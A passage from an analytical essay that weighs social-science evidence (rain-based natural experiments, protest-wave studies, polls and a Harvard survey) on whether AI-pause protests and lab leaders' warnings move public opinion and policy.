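Even a successful campaign may take too long if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, as some campaigners expect. Miller finds hope in the British movement to abolish slavery, which he says changed the public's mind very quickly. But Transformer notes that the law against the slave trade came two decades after abolitionists founded their committee in 1787, and that ending slavery itself took about three more decades.

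### Two ways to move the Overton window

Protesters can also affect what politicians are willing to propose, for example by making a demand familiar. The first time a voter hears that governments should halt AI development, she may wonder what kind of person would suggest it. By the tenth time, she has heard the reasons and perhaps seen a neighbour holding a placard. She may still disagree, but a politician who supports a halt no longer has to explain the idea from the beginning. This works only if people hear the same demand often, and from someone they don't dismiss.

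A protest can also make a milder demand look moderate. Suppose a minister is considering compulsory safety tests for new models. The tests look extreme if she hears only from companies that want no rules and experts who want tests, but they look like a compromise if a crowd outside is calling for a permanent ban. Elmore expected calls for a pause to help inside campaigners in this way. This works only if the minister sees the experts and the crowd as separate groups. Otherwise, the crowd's demand may make the experts look extreme too.

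Campaigners have offered little evidence about which happens with AI. In 2026, PauseAI withdrew its support from the leaders of PauseAI US and condemned attacks on people's character. In the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one of Elmore's defenders wrote that her harshness made it easier for others to speak bluntly. When another reader asked for an argument that this moves the Overton window, the defender offered only personal observation. A third commenter cited a rough consensus among scholars of social movements, but admitted they hadn't looked into the research.

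### Why people signed a letter they expected to fail

A demand can attract attention even when nobody expects it to be met. For *Why They're Worried*, a student course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, chosen from the first hundred signatories with public addresses and from almost all the early ones connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

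Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one. Most did not foresee the catastrophe that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", but he valued the letter as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

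The letter's signatories hoped to reach different people. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, which would help people inside the labs directly. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to alert regulators because he thought signatures alone would make no difference. Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks and possible regulation, even if the moratorium failed.

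About three-quarters of those contacted did not respond, and people with unusual reasons for signing may have been more willing to talk. The interviews also took place after the letter came out, when signatories could see that the labs were carrying on, so some may have remembered being less hopeful than they were when they signed. Still, the answers are a reason not to judge the letter only by whether anyone paused. The number of signatures is also a poor measure of how many people fear extinction, since many signed because they were worried about misinformation, job losses or careless engineering.

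### Can organisers steer the attention they attract?

Voters might come to care about AI and still not get the policy the protesters wanted. One critic of PauseAI's plans compared the movement with an earlier American campaign against railway companies. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to protect the public from the railways, but the railways may have used it to suppress competition. AI companies could similarly set up a joint safety body, win it a place on the panel that decides which research is allowed, and block their rivals' work while continuing their own. The public would believe the government had acted, but the race would continue among fewer companies.

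The movement's members may also want different things. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. Politicians could satisfy many of them with a law on jobs or data centres. Leicht also argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that popular movements cannot revise their demands as fast as the technology changes.

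Some campaigners see this mixture of concerns as an advantage. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that economic worries could get extinction risk onto the political agenda. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the magazine that people who put such worries first may still "believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. PauseAI UK relies partly on its name to keep its demand from getting lost, since anyone who mentions the group also mentions the demand. But the name doesn't control how a legislature responds to public anger.

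The campaigners' main reply is that technical advice achieves little when voters are silent. PauseAI's leaders give the hypothetical example of a member of the European Parliament who is convinced by an expert's excellent briefing but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting a powerful industry and none of her voters have asked her to. They say something similar happened at their Brussels conference in February 2026, when Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

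Politicians have sometimes acted on AI without a mass movement behind them. Transformer credits insiders with helping to bring about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, safety requirements in the EU's AI Act and the UK's AI Security Institute. President Trump has since cancelled the order, and the EU has delayed parts of its law. Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI, has conceded that it would be too strong to say policymakers never act without public pressure. But he argues that they won't accept a lasting international pause without it, because a pause would be costly and a later government could easily abandon one that voters didn't care about.

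That is a good argument for having voters' support, but it doesn't settle who will tell politicians what those voters want. PauseAI UK generally leaves drafting treaties to specialists such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. It therefore depends on politicians calling those specialists rather than the industry's lobbyists once the letters start to arrive.

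## What have protests done to public opinion in other causes?

The public route relies on protests making people care about an issue, agree with the protesters or vote differently. Social scientists have looked for these effects in protests about taxes, race, the environment and women's rights, mostly in the United States. Their estimates range from a dozen extra votes per marcher to no effect.

### Why rain helps

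Suppose towns that held climate marches later elected more green councillors than towns that didn't. The marches may have won votes, but people tend to organise marches where supporters already live, so those towns might have voted green anyway. A researcher can compare towns with similar incomes and past voting, but can't adjust for things nobody recorded, such as a popular teacher who had been winning people over for years. In *Do protests work?*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael Dickens argues that no amount of statistical adjustment solves this problem.

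Researchers can't assign protests to towns at random, but they can use rain as a substitute. Rain keeps people at home, and whether it rains on a particular day has nothing to do with local politics. Rainy regions may vote differently from dry ones, so researchers compare places with the same usual chance of rain on that date. A study that uses chance variation like this is called a natural experiment.

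In the invented example below, two groups of counties have the same population, voting history and usual weather, but it happened to rain in one group on the day of a national march.

| | Dry counties | Rainy counties | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchers | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Later votes for the cause | 60,500 | 60,000 | 500 |

Rain kept 1,000 people from marching and reduced later votes by 500, or half a vote per missing marcher. That figure includes every effect of a person's presence, even indirect ones such as a neighbour hearing about the march and deciding to vote.

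The calculation assumes that rain affected votes only by reducing turnout at the protest. If rain also made a television crew cancel its report, and the missing report accounted for 200 of the 500 lost votes, then each marcher added only 0.3 votes. Rain could also make the march miserable for those who did attend, so that fewer of them stayed involved. The estimate also measures only the effect of people who march when it is dry but stay at home when it rains. They may be less committed than those who march in a storm, and may have more undecided friends to influence.

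Storms are also large. If 100 rainy counties all lay under the same two storms, the researcher has closer to two independent observations than 100. Ignoring this spatial correlation makes a result look more certain than it is. One check, called a placebo test, is to repeat the analysis with rain from days when nobody protested. If rain on a random day in 1993 "predicts" the election just as well, the original result may be a coincidence.

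### Twelve votes per marcher

The Tea Party was a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns, its supporters held rallies in 542 counties. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended, depending on the source. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 that did not.

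Rain cut the share of the population at the rallies by 0.082 percentage points, or about half. In the 2010 U.S. House elections, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 percentage points lower in the rainy counties. Dividing the drop in votes by the drop in attendance gives between 12 and 13 Republican votes per marcher, with a margin of error running from about 4 votes to 21.

Most of those votes must have come from people who didn't march. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies worked by bringing together people who then built local groups. Dry counties had about 13% more Tea Party organisers in 2010, and roughly twice the attendance at that year's rallies. In a survey 18 months after the first rallies, strong support for the movement was about 6 percentage points higher in dry districts, when the average was 12%.

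Votes for Democrats hardly changed. Dickens takes this to mean that the rallies got more people to vote without changing anyone's mind. But the survey also found differences in opinion, for example on whether Americans had lost freedom since 2008, so the rallies probably both raised turnout and changed some minds.

The figure of twelve votes is uncertain for two reasons. First, local newspapers in rainy areas printed about one fewer Tea Party article in the week of the rallies, a drop of 20–25%. That drop is part of the protest's effect if editors were responding to the small crowds, but it breaks the method's main assumption if the weather itself kept reporters away. Second, the placebo tests were less reassuring than the headline statistics. The researchers repeated the analysis on 627 earlier April days, and 9% of them produced a larger effect on the Republican vote, in either direction,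 than the actual protest day. Only 3% did when all the outcomes were averaged together. The rallies probably helped the movement, but the number of votes per marcher is much less certain.

### Earth Day and the long run

On 22 April 1970, Americans held the first Earth Day, with events across the country in support of the environment. In *Every Day Is Earth Day*, Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) used the weather that day to look for effects one and two decades later. They found weaker support for the environment where the weather had been unusually bad, mainly among people who had been of school age in 1970. On Dickens's conversion of their figures, rain lowered support by 0.9 percentage points overall, which could be chance, and by 1.7 points among those who had been under 20, which is less likely to be.

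The study's main weakness is that it cannot show how many people stayed away. The American Economic Association's *The importance of local activism* (2023) says only that bad weather would have "presumably" lowered participation. Without that number, nobody can calculate an effect per participant the way Madestam and colleagues did.

Hungerman and Moorthy also report higher carbon monoxide levels and more birth defects in places that had bad weather on Earth Day. They suggest that weaker local support for the environment led to dirtier air. Rain on other days did not predict birth defects, which Dickens finds persuasive. But of the five pollutants they tested, only carbon monoxide showed a clear change, and two others shifted slightly in the opposite direction from the one expected. The University of Notre Dame's *Study of Earth Day at 50* gives cystic fibrosis as an example of the birth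 defects, but that disease is inherited, so cleaner air could not have prevented it. The finding about young people's attitudes is easier to believe because it depends on fewer causal steps.

### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) examined black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972 and found that nonviolent protest brought press coverage, particularly when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. According to a summary by PoliSciData, this coverage was favourable to civil rights, and the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in nearby counties. Violence by protesters also attracted coverage, but journalists then wrote more about keeping order.

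Wasow used a different method for each finding. For nonviolent protest, he compared counties that had protests with counties that were similar in other ways, such as the size of their black population and whether they were urban. Dickens objects that protests may have been more likely in counties already moving towards the Democrats. For violent protest, Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect, and found that violence reduced the Democrats' share of the white vote by about 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from less than 1 point to about 10. PoliSciData puts the shift towards the Republicans in 1968 at 1.5–7.9%, which may have been enough to decide that year's presidential election.

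Wasow's evidence that violence does damage is stronger than his evidence that peaceful protest helps, which depends on a kind of comparison that can mislead. The political scientist Ryan Enos also warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the results to the present, because the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest and happened when racial tension was near its peak.

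### Fourteen recent waves, mostly without effect

In all of these studies, researchers chose to look at famous movements, which could distort the overall picture. Social Change Lab, defending its report in the discussion under *Protest movements*, argued that five out of five studies were very unlikely to find positive results by chance. That is true if the five are a fair sample of protests, but five positive results are much less surprising if researchers mostly study movements that already look successful.

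Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, avoided much of this problem by starting from a record of about 110,000 protest events between 2017 and 2022. They picked out 14 waves of protest on subjects including gun control, immigration, climate and race, then tracked Twitter posts, Google searches and surveys. One of the surveys had about 1,000 adult respondents every day for a year and a half.

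They compared national opinion before and after each wave of protests began. Because an event that sets off protests, such as a killing by police, can change opinion by itself, they separately examined six waves with no immediate trigger. They also checked whether opinion moved more in counties with more protest.

Tweets and searches about the issue jumped when a wave of protests began and returned to their usual level within two weeks. More people nationwide also named the issue as one of the country's most important problems. That increase was almost absent in the six waves without a trigger and in the comparison between counties, so the protests themselves may not have caused it.

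For most waves of protest, Gethin and Pons report effects on policy opinions close to zero with narrow margins of error, which is stronger evidence of little effect than a small survey that finds nothing. They also found that some people who had been unsure formed an opinion, but that increase, too, came almost entirely from one wave, the Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020.

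Size alone cannot explain why the Floyd protests were the exception. The 2017 Women's March was larger, drawing over 4 million people, and had no consistent effect on opinion. The Floyd protests received exceptional national coverage and followed a shocking death. Gethin and Pons report that *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence* (Reny and Newman, 2021) found that racial attitudes became more liberal across the country, but no more so in areas with more protest. This could mean that people reacted to the killing, or that they saw the protests on television wherever they lived.

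Evidence from the rain method is also inconclusive. Klein Teeselink and Melios used it to estimate that the Floyd protests helped the Democrats in the 2020 election. But when they repeated the analysis with rain from nine other periods, six also appeared to predict the result, including one about a month before the protests began. They suggest this is because a wet June often follows a wet April. Dickens was not convinced and left the study out of his average.

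A later version of Gethin and Pons's paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, adds official election results and again finds minimal effects outside the Floyd protests. It suggests that rule-breaking protests achieve more than orderly ones, and reports that protests generally cause no political backlash unless they turn violent. The evidence on rule-breaking comes from a single exceptional wave of protests, so it is weak evidence that a blockade would work.

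The design can also miss real effects. If a march in Washington changes minds equally in Ohio and Oregon through the evening news, a comparison between counties will not show it. The comparison over time would show it, but only if the change is sudden. If a movement shifts opinion slowly over ten years, each of its protests could appear to have failed.

### Dickens's average

Dickens reviewed the evidence on whether protests work, using only natural experiments with real-world outcomes. He found five such studies, which covered the Tea Party, Earth Day, the George Floyd protests, the Women's March, and Wasow's work on violent protests. He excluded Wasow's findings on nonviolent protests because they did not come from a natural experiment. Dickens gave money to PauseAI US in 2024 and says he would prefer to find that protests work.

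Dickens found comparable figures for the effect of each extra marcher only in the Tea Party and Women's March studies. In the Women's March study, Larreboure and González looked at votes for female candidates in 2018. Rain had not predicted attendance at the march, so they used a statistical procedure to choose a combination of weather measures that did. Dickens saw no obvious fault in this but was wary of the added complexity, which makes mistakes harder to spot.

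His average of the two studies is 11.95, which means that if an extra 0.1% of a county's population marches (100 people in a county of 100,000), the side they support gains about 1.2 percentage points of the vote. The margin of error runs from about 0.4 to 2 points.

Dickens worried about publication bias, the tendency for studies that find no effect to stay unpublished. He had too few studies to test for it directly, so he added a hypothetical study for each real one, equally precise but with an effect of zero. This cut the average effect from 11.95 to 6.43, and chance could then plausibly explain the result. The test is deliberately harsh because it assumes that half of all the research is missing.

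He concluded that the Earth Day study had dealt with spatial correlation and that the Tea Party study had mostly done so. When he averaged Wasow's result on violent protest with the results on peaceful protests, the overall effect was no longer clearly different from zero. His claim that protests work therefore depends on analyzing violent protests separately, which he thinks is justified because the two kinds of protest had such different results.

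Dickens concluded with 90% confidence that protests work in certain contexts, but doubted how far the finding generalises. His confidence is defensible if the claim is only that some protests have worked. The finding is weaker evidence of what a typical protest achieves, because his average is based on two large movements and doesn't include the mostly null results from Gethin and Pons.

### The 3.5% rule

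Campaigners often cite a rule that a movement succeeds once 3.5% of the population takes part. It comes from research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan on campaigns since 1900 to overthrow governments or end foreign occupation. In the United States, 3.5% would be about 12 million people.

Such campaigns are a poor guide to public opinion on AI. They often win when soldiers and officials stop obeying orders, and the researchers counted a success when the ruler fell, even if no one had changed their mind. A crowd that large is also likely only where far more people already want the government gone, so the 3.5% may reflect overwhelming support rather than cause the victory. A group that wants a law on AI could need far fewer people, or could draw a huge crowd and still lose the vote. Gethin and Pons also cite Chenoweth's more recent finding that nonviolent campaigns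 now succeed less often than at any time in more than a century.

### What carries over to a march of 200 people

Individual Tea Party rallies were modest in size, averaging 815 people in the counties that had one, about four times the 200 or so who marched in San Francisco in July 2026. But hundreds of other rallies took place on the same day, a television presenter had helped launch the movement, and the marchers' concerns about tax and spending were familiar to voters.

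Tea Party protesters also had a party to vote for. Those angry about taxes could support the Republican candidate the following year, whereas people at an AI march may find that neither candidate has mentioned a pause in AI development. At 12 votes per marcher, a march of 200 people would produce 2,400 votes, but it isn't clear which candidate would get them. The estimates of votes per marcher therefore can't be applied to AI protests.

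A protest's effect also depends on what it demands. Dickens points out that nationwide protests can't have been far outside the Overton window, and that a more radical demand might be more likely to backfire. A conditional pause may be close enough to what people already accept, but a permanent ban on AGI is further from anything these studies tested. But many people don't yet have a firm position on AI, so their opinions on it could be easier to change than their opinions on race or tax.

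The finding about building a movement may be the most likely to hold at a small scale, because it depends on people meeting one another. In the Tea Party study, every 100 extra marchers in 2009 led to about 9 more local organisers and 79 more marchers the next year. At those rates, a march of 200 would produce 18 or 19 organisers. Even half that number would be a large gain for PauseAI UK, which has about 20 regular volunteers.

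There is little sign of such growth in San Francisco so far. Trazzi's September march was much smaller than the one in July, though some of the drop may be because it was on a Thursday rather than a Saturday. Attendance is also an incomplete measure, since a marcher who starts writing to her representative does more for the cause than before, even if she never marches again.

Public attention to small protests probably fades quickly too. If millions of marchers held people's interest online for only two weeks, a few hundred are unlikely to hold it longer.

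Coverage may matter more than the size of the crowd. Dickens describes a 2021 analysis by Orazani and colleagues, mostly of experiments in which people read about a protest and then gave their opinion of the cause. Reading about nonviolent protest raised support by an average of 0.39 standard deviations in published studies and 0.22 in unpublished ones, both fairly small effects. A news report about a protest of 200 people might have a similar effect on its readers. But people at home can skip the article, unlike people in an experiment, and the opinions people report right after reading may not last until an election.

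Natural experiments are unlikely to settle the question for small protests. Rain in one city on one day gives a researcher only one random event to study, which is why these studies all used protests spread across the country. The nearest AI equivalent is Irreplaceable's day of rallies in 50 cities and campuses in October 2026. If each rally had drawn two dozen people, as the one in San Francisco did, total attendance would have been 1,200. Even at 12 votes per attendee, that would be about 14,000 votes scattered among millions, too few to detect.

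## Has public opinion on AI risk moved, and did demonstrations move it?

Opinion polls could show a change in public attitudes long before it affected an election, but trends are hard to find because pollsters ask most questions about AI only once. Our World in Data, which charts long-run trends, says comparable polling on AI is rare. The best evidence comes from the few questions that a pollster has asked several times in the same words.

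### Worry about extinction fell before it rose

In April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter came out, the polling firm YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs reported the result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) published two more results.

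| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | Just after the pause letter |
| November 2023 | 43% | Six months after the extinction statement |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | Six months after PauseAI's protests in thirteen countries |
| March 2025 | 37% | Two years after the pause letter |
| June 2025 | 43% | Two months before the first hunger strike |

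The June 2025 poll sampled about 1,100 people, which gives a margin of error of around 4 points. The margin for the difference between two polls of that size is nearly 6 points, so the rise in early 2025 is only slightly larger than chance could explain.

The fall from 46% to 36% is too big to be chance, but an earlier question in the April 2023 poll may have inflated the first figure by making people more worried. Before asking about extinction, YouGov told respondents that 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause and had cited "profound risks to society and humanity". Some of the decline was probably real, because YouGov again found nearly half of Americans concerned later that month, when it asked about several possible causes of extinction.

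YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans looks recent. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found in June 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. That October, a study by Clearer Thinking found no significant link between politics and overall concern. But when YouGov asked in March 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. The questions differ too much to say exactly when the gap opened.

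### Most people wanted a pause before anyone marched

In the April 2023 poll, 69% of respondents also supported a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. Support in other surveys that spring ranged from 51% to 61%. PauseAI held its first protest in May, so street protests cannot have created this majority, although the pause letter may have helped.

Pollsters have repeated a few questions about regulation since then. Transformer reports British figures from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that surveys the public every two years. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports Fox News figures on confidence in the American government. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether their government had done too little (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

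| Opinion | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Laws would make me more comfortable with AI (Britain) | 62% in 2023 | 72% two years later |
| The federal government can regulate AI properly (US) | 39% in 2023 | 36% in January 2026 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (US) | 65% in February–March 2026 | 68% in June–July 2026 |

The Annenberg survey is especially useful because 1,241 people answered it both times. With a fresh sample, an apparent change may only reflect different respondents. Among those who answered twice, the share who thought the government had done too little rose by 3.4 points, but the margin of error ranged from a tiny fall to a rise of about 7 points. Their expectations of AI's effect on the country did not clearly change either. But opposition to new data centres in their own area rose by 12.5 points in four months.

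By September 2026, few Americans opposed slowing AI development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said slower development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

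### Few people rank AI among their main concerns

People can be very concerned about AI risk and still rank it below other issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll that asked 3,008 registered American voters for their top two issues. YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. A 2025 poll by Seismic, which Transformer cites, ranked people's worries about AI itself.

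| What people ranked | Where AI or extinction came |
|---|---|
| Political issues | 6% put AI in their top two |
| Causes of human extinction | 9–16% put AI in their top three |
| Worries about AI | Existential risk came last in every demographic group |

In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only about 2% both thought so and put AI in their top two issues. Another 4% put AI in their top two without thinking extinction was likely, so they must have had other reasons, such as jobs or electricity bills.

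Some of these voters may expect extinction but vote on something else because they think it is centuries away or that no politician could prevent it. Others may have given a quick answer to a question they had never considered. In either case, a candidate could safely ignore most of them. In the invented election used earlier to explain salience, 8% of voters decided on AI alone, but in Jain's poll fewer than 8% put AI even in their top two issues.

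Jain's poll ended on 3 June 2026, so it cannot show whether AI became more important to voters before the November elections. The Reuters report on the September poll did mention that noise from data centres was putting pressure on politicians before those elections. In a poll that RealClearPolling described that February, 29% of people named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI improved, compared with 21% who named job losses.

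### How wording changes the answer

Quinnipiac found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is 30 points above the 43% YouGov found 15 months earlier, in June 2025, but the gap isn't a reliable measure of change because the polls asked different questions. YouGov asked about the end of the human race, which is more drastic than a threat to survival, and Quinnipiac's "potentially" makes it easier still to say yes.

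In Politico's poll of 2,064 adults, from 13 to 15 September 2026, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). Another 15% thought the risk was very small, 7% thought there was none and 15% could not answer (Interfax, *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*). The first three groups add up to 63%, which explains headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But someone who picks "moderate" from a list may mean only that the risk isn't negligible.

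"Concerned" is ambiguous too. People may be very concerned because they think extinction is likely, or because it would be so terrible even if they think it very unlikely. Asking for a probability avoids this problem. The research organisation Rethink Priorities did so in June 2023, when it surveyed Americans about the extinction statement. The most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but half of respondents put it at around 15% or higher.

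People can also give poll answers that are hard to reconcile. Android Central (2025) presented a Yahoo/YouGov poll as showing that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the alternatives a pollster offers. Politico found that 48% favoured pausing development to reduce the risks and 31% favoured continuing. When Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, 47% chose it and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few people wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the United States needed it to compete.

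This is bad news for Stop AI, which proposes a ban, and better news for groups that want a pause, though many people who chose a pause in Politico's poll might have preferred a slowdown. None of these three options was a conditional pause, so the polls do not measure support for the demand that Trazzi's marchers made.

### Do the dates point to the protests?

The timing gives little evidence that street protests made people more worried about extinction. Concern fell between April 2023 and the end of 2024, while PauseAI grew from protests in one city to protests in thirteen countries. Concern then rose between March and June 2025, before the hunger strikes began that September, and no march drew hundreds of people until 2026.

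Protests may still have helped. Concern might otherwise have fallen to 30% instead of 36%, and national polls cannot rule this out because they cannot show what would have happened without protests. But a protest by a few dozen people can affect national opinion only if many others hear about it. The Annenberg survey found no sign that people were hearing more about AI in general: 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about it in February and March 2026, and 76% had in June and July. The later interviews were still under way when over 200 people marched through San Francisco.

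The high level of concern in April 2023 also has several possible causes. GPT-4 and the pause letter had both come out in the previous three weeks, and a single poll taken afterward cannot show which of them worried people, or whether people were already just as worried.

The rise in extinction worry in 2025 was part of a wider change in mood. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share of Americans who told YouGov that AI would have a negative effect on society rose from 34% to 47%. More Americans also came to distrust the accuracy of information from AI. Fear of job losses grew too. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% eleven months earlier. Gallup (2026) found a smaller rise on a similar question, from 73% to 79% in a year. People who become gloomier about AI in general may also become more worried about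 extinction, even if they have never heard of PauseAI.

Public opinion on AI can change quickly, as it has on data centres. People living near a data centre can hear it, and many Americans blame AI for higher electricity bills, whereas the risk of extinction is harder to notice. The Annenberg survey did not cover why people had changed their minds about data centres, but a problem people experience themselves probably needs less publicity to change opinion than a prediction about future machines does.

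### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

National polls show when opinion changed, but they don't record what each person heard between polls. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people immediately before and after they heard the case for extinction risk at a public lecture at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes.

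Kestin put counterarguments to Soares. One was that language models learn from human writing and might therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

Of the about 180 people who attended, 129 answered an anonymous survey beforehand and 113 answered it afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven probability ranges, such as 40–60%.

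The average answer rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. The median rose further, from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range (50% to 70%, using midpoints), because a few people near the middle can move it by a whole range. The median therefore makes the event sound more persuasive than it was.

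The results depended strongly on how much people already knew:

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing. Only two of the experts changed their answer, so the apparent fall in that group may be due to chance. Still, the pattern fits the earlier argument about lab researchers, that persuasion works better on newcomers than on people who know the subject. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the same speech should change more minds in a town hall than outside a lab.

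However, the comparison is flawed because the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event. Someone whose mind the talk had changed might have realised how little she knew before and rated her prior knowledge lower than she would have before the talk. That would make the talk look more persuasive among newcomers than it was.

People also became more confident in their estimates, with the share who were very or completely confident rising from 17% to 28%. The share who agreed with the extinction statement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

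This was an unusual audience. In a July 2023 poll of American voters that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% agreed with the extinction statement, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates about 40% did. AI researchers who answered a similar question about the probability of extinction in 2023 gave a median of 5%, a tenth of this audience's estimate before the talk. People who attend a talk on AI extinction risk are probably more open to the idea than the general public.

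The study also had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions without hearing the talk. The organisers could have created one by choosing attendees by lottery, surveying everyone who applied twice that evening, and comparing how much each group's answers changed. Without a control group, some of the rise could come from people thinking harder the second time or feeling that they ought to agree with the speaker. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the researchers, so he had an interest in the result.

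Even if the talk changed minds, a protest might not. The Harvard audience heard an hour of argument, with someone raising objections, while a driver passing a march may see only a placard and a blocked road. Soares also spoke at the San Francisco march that month, but most of his listeners there already agreed with him. The second survey came right after the talk, so it doesn't show whether any change lasted.

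### Do people follow the marchers or the experts?

Few voters have time to study AI, so they may adopt the views of people who seem to know about it, or of politicians they already support. Researchers call this following elite cues. If most people form opinions on AI this way, a statement by a lab leader or a prominent scientist could shift public opinion much more than a march.

The best evidence on whether demonstrations moved public opinion comes from September 2026. A researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger echoed the warning. Amodei then called for slower development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown. Trazzi's march, three days before the poll ended, drew a few dozen people. If anyone influenced national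 opinion that month, the labs were much more likely to have done so than the marchers.

Polls differ on how much opinion moved. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing worry in the United States, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain after a week of warnings. But the share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact rose only from 36% in August to 39%, which could be chance. Quinnipiac found little change since March in how many people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The warnings may have made people more afraid of a catastrophe without changing their opinion of the AI they already use.

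The fear may also be brief. Most of these polls were taken within two weeks of the warnings, and public interest in much larger protest movements has faded that quickly. Pollsters tend to ask about extinction when it is in the news, so they are more likely to record alarm than to learn whether it lasts.

The public may listen to lab leaders who warn about AI, even though 74% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in them, because a warning can be more convincing when the speaker stands to lose from it. A smoker who wouldn't believe a tobacco executive who said cigarettes were safe might still believe one who said they caused cancer. Critics who suspect that talk of all-powerful AI is good for business will not find Amodei's warning more convincing on these grounds, but a researcher who gives up his job is harder to accuse of advertising.

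People may also have taken cues from politicians. According to The Blaze, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence that month, while President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race. People on both sides could read about the same incidents and warnings from executives, yet conservatives were no more worried about extinction than in 2023, possibly because they were listening to Trump.

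The evidence for a political divide is mixed, though. In Politico's poll, 61% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. CBS News found that views on AI did not closely follow party lines. Voters can also get conflicting signals from within their own party, since Trump's ally Steve Bannon wanted federal action.

Public opinion can also influence lab leaders. They know that AI is unpopular, and some may have called for a slowdown partly to win the public's trust. News of that summer's intrusion at Hugging Face could also have alarmed voters and executives independently of each other.

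A randomised experiment could help separate these effects. Researchers would show one group a report of a march, another a lab leader's warning and a third an unrelated article, then ask all three the same questions a few weeks later. Comparing the first two groups would show which kind of message was more persuasive to people who read it. The experiment would not measure how many people see each kind of message in ordinary life, where a lab leader has a large advantage.

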